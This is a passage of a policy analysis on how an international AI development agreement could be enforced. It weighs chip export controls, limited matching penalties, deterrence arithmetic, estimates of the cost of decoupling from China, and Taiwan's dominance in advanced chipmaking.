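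Withholding chips has a limited effect because those already in the country keep working. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips may be unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their proposed rule for new chips would not apply to such a facility, though its owner would fall further behind each year without replacements.

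### An American doctrine for economic pressure

These drafts contain little about when a government should use its power to cut others off. Kilcrease, a former US trade official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tries to answer that question for the United States. In an April 2026 report, she assesses 20 cases of American economic pressure against 11 criteria and draws nine principles from them.

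The first three principles concern what a government should settle in advance. It needs a theory of victory, which explains how economic harm is supposed to produce the political result it wants, a theory of failure, which sets out when to admit that the pressure has not worked, and a theory of restraint, which limits what it will do, for example to protect its alliances or its future leverage. The other six deal mainly with building and maintaining pressure. Under them, a government should plan for the target's efforts to adapt and apply enough pressure to affect its decisions without hardening its resolve.

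Kilcrease is more cautious about chokepoints than many advocates of the leverage view. An effective chokepoint is only one of her 11 criteria, and she thinks individual chokepoints matter less than the overall balance of economic power. Russia is her clearest example. The United States and its allies had great power over international finance but were unwilling to cut off Russian energy completely because their own economies and the world market needed it.

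Kilcrease rates six phases of modern sanctions and counts only one as a success, the pressure on Iran before the 2015 nuclear deal. The demand was limited to Iran's nuclear program, American allies had time to find other oil suppliers, and China shared the goal and took part in the talks. A demand that China admit AI inspectors could be just as narrow, but China would be the target, so the coalition would lose the country whose cooperation helped most in the Iran case.

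Another of her criteria is reversibility, meaning that the pressure depends on what the target does. Technology controls often fail this test because they are usually meant to limit a rival's military abilities rather than change its behavior. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips would also fail, because it applies however China behaves on AI safety.

### Leverage that its holders are unlikely to face

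The main objection to this view is that the United States and its allies control most of the scarce inputs. They can withhold them from China, but it is much less clear who would use that control against the United States or its allies. If an American company carried out a forbidden training run with its government's approval, sanctions would require the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cut off a country that helps protect them.

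The Cold War offers some evidence of how such groups treat their own members. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to Kilcrease, CoCom could not punish members or companies that broke the rules. A 1951 American law threatened to end aid to countries that violated the controls, but no president ever used it. In the 1980s, Toshiba and a Norwegian company sold submarine technology to the Soviet Union. Congress then banned imports from both companies, but softened the ban because the Defense Department depended on their products.

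An AI agreement enforced mainly by withholding chips would have the same bias. Belfield acknowledges that critics could see his proposal as unfair in the way many see the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with one set of states deciding what the others may have. China would be accepting penalties that the United States would almost never face. Before signing, it would presumably want to keep some way of punishing an American violation, most obviously its control of refined rare earths.

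## The view that only limited, matching penalties are credible

If the United States broke an AI agreement, China could stop exporting refined rare earths, and the United States could respond by cutting off more chips. Proponents of limited penalties doubt that either government would start such an exchange over a breach. They think a state can credibly threaten a state central to the supply chain only with narrow penalties that roughly match the violation and that it could sustain. Under a similar World Trade Organization rule, a government that wins a trade dispute against a country that still won't comply may withdraw trade concessions only up to the value of the harm it suffered.

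### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two ways one country can depend on another. A country's sensitivity is the harm it suffers from an outside change before it can adjust. Its vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adjusted. In one of their examples, two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, so a price rise hurts both at first. If only one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

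By this distinction, a Chinese ban on gallium would mostly test American sensitivity, while losing access to TSMC's factories would expose American vulnerability.

Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can do the other serious and lasting economic harm. This discourages heavy sanctions because the sender expects a counter-sanction that would still be hurting it years later. The effect on violations is less direct. If neither government would deliberately order a full cut-off, a violator need not fear one as a punishment. But it might fear that a dispute over a secret training run would escalate beyond either side's control, as each answered the other's last measure with a slightly harsher one. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

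The same fear makes small violations safer, because a violator can guess that the other side will let a minor breach pass rather than risk a trade war. Glenn Snyder similarly argued in 1965 that the more both sides feared a nuclear war, the safer it might seem to start a small conventional one. Limited penalties are meant to give governments a response to a minor breach other than ignoring it or starting a trade war.

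The sender's demand matters as well as the size of the penalty. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, applies three conditions for economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The first two amount to Hirschman's unequal dependence, and the third is that the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls on China met none of them. They failed the third, it says, because Washington was in effect asking China to accept American dominance in advanced technology indefinitely. A demand for inspections would be far smaller, and China would already have agreed to it once.

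The essay also argues that mutual vulnerability would make a hotline for reporting AI incidents self-enforcing. This is plausible, since neither government gains much by hiding an accident that could spread. The same argument is less plausible for a limit on training, which each government might like to break while the other kept to it.

### Penalties small enough to carry out

| Penalty | Example | Main weakness |
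|---|---|---|
| Suspended chip licenses | Washington stops approving H200 sales to China for a year | Chinese companies order few of these chips |
| Withheld technical cooperation | A violator loses access to shared methods for testing models | Hurts only if the cooperation was valuable |
| Matching suspension of treaty duties | China bars inspectors from one site, so the United States closes one of its own | Weakens the agreement itself |
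| Tariff on one sector | A 10 percent duty on the target's machinery | The target can respond with its own tariff |
| Listing of one laboratory or firm | The lab behind a secret run goes on the Entity List | The government that ordered the run loses little |

Withholding cooperation has a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that states which break that treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, such as power reactors and medical isotopes. An AI agreement would need to offer its members a benefit of similar value before it could threaten to withdraw it. Such a benefit would be hardest to find for the United States and China, which build their own models.

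Matching suspension is probably the most credible item in the table, because it does the sender little harm. A government that closes one of its own data centers to inspectors may even welcome the privacy. But each round of matching leaves both sides knowing less about what the other is doing.

There is good evidence that the United States is willing to impose small penalties on China. CNAS's *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem* (2024) describes how Washington responded to Chinese pressure on Hong Kong, a spy balloon over the United States and aggression in the South China Sea. Washington put controls on a handful of companies and personal sanctions on some officials, but did not use its most powerful financial sanctions. CNAS calls this restraint defensible because harsher measures could look like economic war. This record is much weaker evidence that small penalties change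 China's behavior. CNAS does not credit them with any change in Chinese policy, though nobody can know what Beijing would have done without them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects even less from material penalties. Finke considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries in which no member can switch off another's chips, and assumes that "only minor material factors" would bind the great powers. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a small penalty could matter mostly as a public record that a state cheated. Finke adds that reputation is worth more if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

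### How small penalties add up

A small penalty can still deter if it lasts long enough. Suppose a state gains g once from a violation, then loses L to the penalty in every later period. Governments care less about later losses than immediate ones, so each period counts for only a fraction δ of the one before it. The discounted losses add up to Lδ + Lδ² + Lδ³ + … = Lδ/(1−δ), and the penalty deters the violation if this sum is at least g.

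Let g be 50 and L be 10. If δ is 0.9, the sum is 90 and the penalty deters the violation. If δ is 0.8, the sum is 40 and the penalty fails to deter it. The threshold is about 0.83. A penalty that looks trivial next to the violation can therefore deter a patient government but not a slightly less patient one.

Patience here includes the expectation that the penalty will last. If a government with a δ of 0.9 sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the sender will lift the penalty, its effective δ falls to 0.81. The sum of the discounted penalties then falls to about 43, less than the gain of 50, so the violation is worthwhile again. Even if the government is certain that the penalty will stay in place until a fixed end date, the penalty would have to last eight periods to outweigh that gain. If the periods are years, that is two full American presidential terms, whereas Carter's grain embargo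 lasted sixteen months.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) generalizes this result to two parties that have signed a contract and deal with each other indefinitely. Both can rationally comply if they are patient enough. The proof assumes that each side always detects a violation and that both then stop cooperating. Neither assumption is safe for AI. If the sender had only a 50% chance of detecting the violation in the example, the expected penalty at a δ of 0.9 would be 45, which is too little to deter it.

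### A violation that could decide everything

Some violations could be worth far more than 50. A country that secretly built a superintelligent system might gain so large a lead that no later penalty would matter to it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build such a system, traces this premise to prominent people in the field. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain robust military superiority.

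This objection weakens the limited-measures view in two ways. If g were 1,000 and δ were 0.9, the penalty would have to cost the violator about 111 in every period. That is more than the total cost of the broad embargo in the skeptics' example, so the penalty could not reasonably be called limited. A state with a decisive lead might also be able to stop others from punishing it at all, in which case L would be zero.

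How often the objection applies depends on what AI can do. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a decisive lead over a nuclear power would require undermining its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might gain no decisive advantage. The objection is therefore very strong when the violation is a secret attempt at superintelligence, but weak when it is something like a late declaration of a few thousand chips.

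One reply is that a government might not want superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the rivalry between superpowers and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence need not go against a state's interest. If a government thinks it would probably lose control of the system, g could be small or even negative. But the paper concedes that there is currently little room for a moratorium, and this reasoning would not persuade a government confident that it could control a superintelligence.

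Early detection is a more practical reply, because the other side can then act before the lead becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind, which is close to Finke's estimate of about seven months for the actual American lead over China. The follower would need twelve months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. If the leader found out in time, it would restart its own development, which is a form of matching suspension.

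Gan assigns each country a value for each outcome. Each gets 2.5 if both respect a pause and 1.0 if they race openly, while a country that advances secretly and meets no response gets 3.2. A country that kept waiting while its rival advanced would get only 0.6, less than it would get by racing, so its threat to restart is credible. A cheater caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, so a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to make cheating worse on average than respecting the pause.

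The 32 percent figure is encouraging, but it depends heavily on values that Gan chose for illustration, which make a successful breakout only a little better than an honest pause. If a successful breakout were worth 10 and the other values stayed the same, the chance of detection would have to be about 83 percent. Gan also notes that at 32 percent, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that regards a rival's breakout as intolerable would want a much higher chance of detection.

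The time available for a response also shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project that starts later goes faster. After two years, the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up. Monitoring therefore has to intensify, and in Gan's main example it costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, that point comes after about 11 months. Two equally advanced countries have a harder problem, because a cheater takes the lead immediately. If a six-month lead were decisive, no monitoring they would pay for could sustain the pause.

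The penalty in this model also endangers the country that imposes it. Gan assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if one country advances and 40 percent if both do. By restarting, the leader recovers its strategic position but doubles the risk that the agreement was supposed to reduce.

Other proposals try to slow a violation instead of punishing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verification and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take at least 25 years, leaving plenty of time for small penalties to accumulate. This delay depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the amount may fall, so that more actors could break an agreement. They define an "enforcement breaking point" at which a given control stops working.

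Some replies reject limited measures for this kind of violation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other's most dangerous projects by threatening to disable them, which would slow both sides. Scher and colleagues justify their treaty's military option by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. On both views, a suspended license or a tariff would not stop a state that thought it was about to win.

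### Violations too small to punish

A state can also cheat a little at a time. Suppose the sender ignores any violation worth less than 20. A target could then commit five violations worth 10 each and gain the same 50 without being penalized. It might underreport some chips, delay an inspection by a week, and run a training job slightly over the limit. Each incident might also have an innocent explanation.

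In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest escalating in steps. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the suspect shut down its data centers during the investigation, though this could be very expensive. To deter a string of ambiguous violations, the enforcing states could impose a partial penalty, or the full penalty only some of the time.

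In the repeated game, a limited penalty could still deter violations. When δ is 0.9, a fifth of the earlier penalty, or a one-in-five chance of all of it, imposes an expected loss of 18. That outweighs the 10 gained from a violation, and it does less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

Penalties can also grow with a state's past violations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities which successfully shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water often punished first offenses lightly and repeated ones more severely. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds graduated penalties to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Each violation raises the penalty for the next, and old violations can gradually fade from the record. A player who thinks ahead then has a reason to avoid even violations that carry a small penalty.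 But the example relies on an institution that keeps the record and imposes the penalties, and no institution has that power over the United States or China.

Deadlines could make it harder to stall at the lower steps. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the Executive Council calls for a surprise inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The later steps are less clear, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to design an escalation ladder for such an agreement as an open research question.

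Years of small penalties may also make the threat of severe ones less credible. CNAS warns that American restraint could lead Beijing to assume that it would escape harsh sanctions even after a conflict over Taiwan. CNAS wants Washington to save its most severe measures for acute crises and to make clear that it would use them. Beijing would have to judge that threat by estimating how much the United States was prepared to lose by breaking off trade with China.

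## What it would cost to cut trade with China

Estimates of what the United States would lose by cutting trade with China range from half a percent of its national spending to nearly $14 trillion. The lower figure is a permanent yearly loss after the economy has adjusted, and the higher one is the cost of building replacement supply chains over about 25 years, so the two barely conflict. Most of the studies model a crisis over Taiwan or a new cold war, so their estimates are a proxy for the cost of a dispute over an AI agreement.

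### The main estimates

*What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed estimates of losses by country. It models 43 countries and 56 industries that buy materials from one another. In its scenario, all trade stops between a Western bloc (the G7 countries and the rest of the European Union) and a bloc of China and Russia, while neutral countries keep trading with both. Germany's national spending (by households, government and investors) falls by 5 percent in the first few months. The loss shrinks to about 3 percent over the first year and eventually settles at 1.26 percent. In the long run the United States loses 0.51 percent and China 2.05 percent.

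In *Fragmentation in Global Trade* (2023), International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Bolhuis, Chen and Kett model a wider split, in which the United States and the EU stop trading with China and Russia and every other country has to join one side. They estimate that this would lower world output by 2.3 percent in the long run. In a milder scenario, the United States and the EU stop all trade with Russia but only high-tech trade with China, and the loss in output is 0.3 percent.

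*Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion in trade and finance at risk of interruption. An earlier Rhodium study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated that reduced trade with China would cost the United States $190 billion a year.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, model cutting trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries among 80 economies, one pair at a time, and assume that prices have no time to adjust. Another recent study, by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, instead estimated what the West would have to invest to duplicate its China-linked supply chains, according to Global Trade Review's *Supply chain decoupling from China could cost US$23.6tn by 2050*.

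| Study | What stops | Method | Time horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baqaee and colleagues | All Western trade with China and Russia | Model of 43 countries | First months | Germany 5.0%, China up to 7.8% |
| Baqaee and colleagues | The same | The same | Long run | Germany 1.26%, Japan 1.24%, Canada 0.86%, United States 0.51%, China 2.05% |
| Bolhuis and colleagues | All trade between two world blocs | Model of 145 countries | Long run | World 2.3%, low-income countries 4.3% |
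| Bolhuis and colleagues | US and EU high-tech trade with China, all their trade with Russia | The same | Long run | World 0.3% |
| Atlantic Council | Payments through China's largest banks | Count of trade and financial flows | Immediate | At least $3 trillion at risk |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Nothing, but a 25% tariff applies to all US–China trade | Joint study with Rhodium Group | By 2025 | United States $190 billion a year |
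| Bhattathiripad and Veetil | All trade between China and Vietnam | Model of 80 economies with fixed prices | Immediate | Vietnam about 10%, China under 1% |
| EY-Parthenon, in Global Trade Review | Reliance on Chinese supply chains | Estimate of investment needed | To 2050 | United States $13.7 trillion, eurozone $9.1 trillion, UK $0.8 trillion |

The percentages refer to national spending, output or total economic activity, depending on the study, so small differences between rows mean little. The World Economic Forum's global estimate is higher than either of the two in the table. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The WEF warns that global economic fragmentation is costing*, it expects an escalation to cost up to 6.4 percent of world output, but that covers economic and financial fragmentation in general, not just a break with China.

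### Trade at risk is not lost output

The $3 trillion figure is the Atlantic Council's estimate of the value of payments that sanctions could interrupt. The Council started from China's cross-border trade and investment and assumed that the four biggest banks handle a share of it equal to their share of Chinese banks' foreign assets. The economic loss could be smaller, because an exporter that finds another bank within a month loses at most a month of sales. In the South China Morning Post, Magnier reported the figure as a "colossal US$3 trillion toll on the global economy", as if the whole sum would disappear.

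Lost output can also exceed the value of the trade that stops. In 2022 a shortage of wire connectors, which coincided with lockdowns in China, delayed production of Boeing's 737. Connectors cost very little compared with an airliner, so the value of the missing connectors would have understated the damage. For the same reason, the Atlantic Council warns that its figures for industrial sanctions far understate the total harm.

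EY-Parthenon's $13.7 trillion, about $550 billion a year over 25 years, is also not lost output, since much of it would presumably pay for factories and workers in the United States. It is still a cost, because the country would be building things it can already buy from China. Costs would be highest for chips, batteries and data centers, according to The Next Web's *Decoupling from China would cost the West $23.6tn*. *Trump has tried to decouple from China* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that economists consider a full decoupling unrealistic in some ways, whatever the price.

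The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed its $190 billion estimate among the costs of full decoupling, which could mislead readers. According to the South China Morning Post, the figure is based on a 25 percent tariff on all trade in both directions. A complete break would presumably cost more.

### How easily buyers can switch suppliers

In the studies that do estimate lost output, the result depends mainly on the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers in different countries when costs change. Bolhuis and colleagues approximate its effect on prices. If a country loses the suppliers that received a share π of its spending on some good, and the trade elasticity is θ, the price of that good rises by a factor of about (1/(1−π))<sup>1/θ</sup>.

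Suppose a fifth of a country's spending on machinery goes to China, so π is 0.2, and machinery makes up a tenth of national spending. In the first few months, θ might be 0.5, the value Baqaee and colleagues use for that period. Losing the Chinese imports then raises the price of machinery by 56 percent, and buying as much of it as before costs an extra 5.6 percent of national spending. With θ at 4, their long-run value, losing the same imports raises the price by about 6 percent, and the extra cost is 0.6 percent.

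| Share of supply lost | Price if switching is hard (θ = 0.5) | Price if switching is easy (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 times higher than before, or +56% | +6% |
| 95% | 400 times the old price | 2.1 times the old price |

The bottom row shows a case closer to a chokepoint. At 400 times the old price, most buyers in practice go without. Even when switching is easy, the price more than doubles because there are so few other suppliers.

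In the full model of Baqaee and colleagues, the same change in θ reduces Germany's loss from 5.0 to 1.26 percent. The reduction is about fourfold, compared with roughly tenfold in the simple example, presumably because buyers in the full model can also cut back on goods that have become expensive.

Evidence on how quickly buyers switch suppliers comes largely from tariff changes. Bolhuis and colleagues cite research finding that the elasticity after one year is 36 percent of its long-run value, which it can take seven to ten years to reach. Baqaee and colleagues use 1.5 for one year and 4 for the long run, nearly the same ratio. But a tariff is a mild shock compared with a total cut-off, and they admit that natural experiments on that scale are rare. Even the long-run effects are highly uncertain. The IMF economists' estimate of the world's loss from a two-bloc split ranges from 1.9 to 7.0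 percent when they use other published elasticities.

Other kinds of substitution, such as using more labor or equipment when materials run short, seem to matter less. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) lists estimates of how easily firms do this, ranging from 0.4 to 0.9, with 0.6 for Japanese firms in the year after the 2011 earthquake. In its simulation of a closed Strait of Hormuz, going from one end of that range to the other changes the world's loss only from 2.71 to 2.89 percent.

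Buyers may also adapt faster in an emergency than in normal times. Baqaee and colleagues point out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within months of losing Russian supplies in 2022, work it had expected to take years. They also find that Germany could avoid the deep initial loss by phasing out trade with China over three years. A sanctioning state that has already reduced its dependence on China can therefore threaten more credibly, though China can use the same years to reduce its own dependence.

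*Calculating the Costs of Decoupling* (2023), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, objects that a complete stop in trade is unrealistic and that conclusions drawn from it are therefore problematic. Baqaee and colleagues had already described it as a worst case that sets an upper limit on the cost of milder measures. That limit is not firm, because their model leaves out the spiral in which people who lose income spend less, causing others to lose their jobs. They suggest that this could raise Germany's initial loss to about 6.5 percent. A financial panic could raise it further.

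### Banks, single industries and AI chips

Governments would more likely restrict part of their trade with China than all of it. Sanctions on a small bank cost the country imposing them almost nothing. In 2017 the United States cut China's Bank of Dandong off from the US financial system for helping North Korea evade sanctions. The bank had handled only $844 million in cross-border payments the year before, according to the Atlantic Council. But it stayed connected to other Chinese banks, which let it keep serving sanctioned customers. A measure like this is mostly a warning that larger banks could be next.

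Sanctions on China's central bank and four largest commercial banks would suddenly make it hard for exporters to receive foreign currencies, mainly dollars and euros, in which China settles 77 percent of its trade. CNAS's *No Winners in This Game* (2023) calls the disruption "unknown but likely enormous". The harm to China might then fade as exporters moved to other banks and a weaker Chinese currency made their goods cheaper abroad, but the countries imposing the sanctions would already have faced the worst disruption.

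The Atlantic Council also considers a ban on trade with five Chinese industries: chemicals, metals, electronics, aviation and shipbuilding. The ban would disrupt at least $378 billion in trade, of which $153 billion is G7 content that these industries import and $225 billion is Chinese content that they sell to the G7. The study compares more than 15 million Chinese jobs with 1.3 million in the G7. This makes the ban look far worse for China, but the Chinese number appears to include jobs that depend on exports to every country, while the G7 number covers only sales to these Chinese industries.

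Aerospace is the study's example of a narrower target, because China's airliners depend on foreign engines. Cutting off China's two largest aerospace companies would stop about $2.2 billion of G7 exports. If China replied by refusing Western aircraft and parts, another $33 billion would be at risk, about fifteen times as much. A later study by the same two organizations looked at Chinese retaliation more broadly. According to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan crisis would risk hundreds of billions in G7 exports*, that study estimated that more than $79 billion of American exports would be at risk in a moderate scenario, including cars and spending by Chinese tourists.

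None of these studies isolates AI chips. The closest estimate is the loss of 0.3 percent of world output in the IMF economists' milder scenario, which covers all electronics, machinery and transport equipment as well as trade with Russia. Cutting off trade in chips alone would probably cost less in the same model. The United States has already given up many of its AI chip sales to China. As in aerospace, the larger cost would probably come from Chinese retaliation, such as a ban on exports of refined metals.

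The cost also depends on whether the sanctioning country stops buying or stops selling. *The Economics of Decoupling*, a Bocconi University working paper, argues that a country which shuts out Chinese imports hurts itself more than China. Its consumers must buy more expensive goods elsewhere, while Chinese consumers keep their full choice of goods unless their government retaliates. The Kiel result differs partly because Baqaee and colleagues model the whole Western bloc stopping trade in both directions. The Bocconi argument is a strong objection to import bans on China but a weaker one to withholding chips, because an export ban reduces what China can buy.

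### Who would pay

Baqaee and colleagues find that, in the long run, Germany would lose about two and a half times as large a share of its national spending as the United States. Japan would lose about the same share as Germany, and the Netherlands would lose even more. The other European countries would lose between 0.47 and 0.69 percent. An American president could therefore ask Japan and the Netherlands, which both make chipmaking machines, to accept proportionally much larger losses than the United States would.

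Bhattathiripad and Veetil find that if the United States cut trade with any one of its 79 partners, including China, it would lose a smaller share of its economic activity than the partner would. China would also lose the smaller share in a break with any partner except the United States. Large economies come out ahead mainly because the same loss in dollars is a smaller fraction of their activity. The size of the American trade deficit has almost no effect on the result. This difference in economic size also means that many of China's neighbors could hardly afford to join a coalition against it, as the figure for Vietnam shows.

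The heaviest losses may fall on countries that take no part in the dispute. Low-income countries do badly in the IMF economists' two-bloc scenario because they depend on trade in raw materials, which are hard to replace. In the milder scenario, where they can trade with everyone, they gain slightly as trade shifts toward them. Countries that impose sanctions and want support from poorer countries have a good reason not to make them choose a side.

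Within the sending countries, the losses would be concentrated. German exports to China are worth only about 2.6 percent of national spending, but most of them are machinery and vehicles. The Atlantic Council expects Germany to resist a ban that includes chemicals, and the French, British and American aircraft industries to suffer from one that includes aviation. Poorer consumers would lose too, because cheap imports take up more of their budgets. According to an IMF report described by Daily Sabah, a break in trade would hurt them and low-income countries most. Governments could compensate some of these groups, as Carter did with American farmers, but his embargo still failed.

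### What the losses imply for the three views

The skeptics' case is strongest in the first few months. Germany's initial loss of 5 percent would be close to the 5.7 percent by which its economy shrank in 2009, its worst year since the Second World War. Few governments would accept a recession like that in response to a refused inspection. But the loss would shrink over time to about a quarter of its initial size. A target hoping to outlast the countries imposing sanctions would therefore do best to hold out through the first year, when their voters are suffering most. China's own loss would shrink in about the same proportion, so it would have less reason to give in later.

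The long-run figures partly support the leverage view. As a share of national spending, China would lose about four times as much as the United States but only 1.6 times as much as Germany. In Drezner's terms, the wider gap in costs should lead China to concede more to the United States than to Germany. But even a wide gap may not be enough if China values the violation highly. A government might accept a permanent loss of 2 percent, though serious, for a program it expected to bring a decisive military lead.

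The estimates confirm one part of the case for limited measures, that small penalties are affordable, at least before China retaliates. But the Atlantic Council expects sanctions on small banks or a few officials to have little effect on Chinese conduct. As the aerospace example illustrates, a penalty also stays limited only if China limits its response, and no trade model can predict whether it would.

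Measuring how quickly each side could replace particular AI inputs would change these judgments most. Models with 50 or so industries group advanced processors with ordinary electronics, which makes the processors look far easier to replace than they are. Such grouping can lower the estimated losses. When Bolhuis and colleagues split raw materials into separate commodities, the estimated loss from ending all international trade more than doubled for low-income countries, though it rose only 4 percent for advanced economies.

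A similar breakdown for chips, chipmaking machines and refined metals could change the answer in either direction. The leverage view would look much stronger if Chinese developers needed many years to replace American processors while American factories could find gallium elsewhere within months. If the reverse were true, the penalty Washington was threatening would hurt American industry first. Researchers could estimate these replacement times from company records of past shortages, as economists did with Japanese firms after the 2011 earthquake.

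## Whether Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, can be sanctioned

American AI companies would find TSMC's processors harder to replace than almost anything they buy from China. If Taiwan broke an AI agreement, for example by letting TSMC supply undeclared chips, a boycott of its chips would badly hurt the countries that imposed it. Taiwan has long hoped that this dependence would protect it from a Chinese invasion.

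### The silicon shield

The name for this hope goes back at least to *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, a newspaper article by Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong. Addison (2000) pointed out that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. His argument did not yet depend on advanced processors. Addison (2001) mentioned Japanese companies that had moved much of their memory chip and notebook computer production to Taiwan.

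Hsieh (2019) describes two ways Addison expected the shield to work. China would hesitate to attack because a war would damage its own economy, and other countries would intervene because they could not do without Taiwan's chips.

The first mechanism assumes that Chinese leaders would put off unification to avoid an economic loss. The United States Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict* considers it unclear how much Xi Jinping would sacrifice. American export controls also give China less to lose, because a war cannot deprive Chinese companies of chips that TSMC is already barred from selling them. According to SemiWiki, some commentators even think Taiwan's chip factories make an invasion more likely. Under a proposal called "Broken Nest", Taiwan would destroy the factories if China attacked, so that there would be less to seize. But this would also remove one of the main reasons for the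 United States to intervene.

The doubts about American intervention are at least as serious. Bloomberg Economics, in an analysis reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), thinks damage to the factories may be unavoidable in a war, so the United States might intervene and still lose the chips. It also notes that Trump has questioned the logic of defending Taiwan. The United States also needs the factories in Taiwan less as TSMC makes more chips in Arizona.

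Taiwan's position as the main maker of advanced chips probably protects it better against sanctions than against an invasion. China's leaders may want unification more than prosperity, but a coalition enforcing an AI agreement is unlikely to harm its own AI industry over an undeclared shipment.

### TSMC's share of the market

TSMC has become more dominant since 2024, when it had 64.4 percent of contract chipmaking revenue (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*). Its share reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4 percent (ANI, 2026, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*).

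Bloomberg Economics estimates, based on 2024 data, that Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory). The more familiar figure of over 90 percent dates from the early 2020s and covers only the newest generation of chips.

Less exact evidence suggests that TSMC makes nearly all AI processors produced outside China. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that every AI customer was working with the company, according to the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews. Wei has an interest in saying so, and a customer that works with TSMC may also buy elsewhere. Still, the main known exception is Huawei, which has turned to SMIC.

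### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost

Estimates of the damage come from studies of war and blockade. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics modeled several scenarios and added up losses from missing chips, disrupted trade and financial panic. For simplicity, it assumed that a war or blockade would last a year.

| Scenario | Advanced electronics output | US–China trade | World GDP | US GDP | China GDP |
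|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | Falls 75% outside China | Stops | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
| Chinese blockade of Taiwan | Falls 60% | 50% tariffs | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| Higher tensions | No chip shortage | 25% tariffs | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% |

The estimated chip losses assume that chips are what supply chain experts call a "golden screw", a part without which production stops. Bloomberg's economists assume that if the supply of advanced chips falls by about 60 percent, the output of smartphones and other products that use them falls by the same share. For cars and home electronics, which use older chips, the fall is 30 percent in a blockade. Stockpiles would soften these losses, but the economists expect them to run out within weeks.

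Bloomberg's estimate of the loss from a war has hardly changed in two years. Its earlier figures, cited in MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), were $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade. The new figure for a war is $10.6 trillion, and a 5.3 percent loss from a blockade would be about $5.9 trillion. The new factories in Arizona could not have reduced the new estimates by much, because the model uses capacity data from 2024. Rhodium Group's 2022 estimate for a blockade was lower, at over $2 trillion in economic activity at risk, but it left out sanctions and any military response.

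For the economy as a whole, these estimates are best read as an upper bound on the cost of a sanctions dispute. A blockade stops shipments of all Taiwanese chips, including those for cars and washing machines, while a boycott could be limited to AI processors. The blockade scenario also includes new tariffs between China and the West and a financial shock from a military crisis. A government planning a boycott can also stockpile chips first and end the boycott whenever it likes.

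The bound is much less reassuring for the AI industry, which could lose nearly as many processors in a boycott as in a blockade. Bloomberg's economists warn that American markets and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, and that a crash could make losses larger than they modeled. TSMC's ten biggest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion. A boycott of AI chips alone would spare carmakers, but it would hit the companies whose shares have driven much of the stock market's recent rise.

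### Ways to put pressure on Taiwan without a boycott

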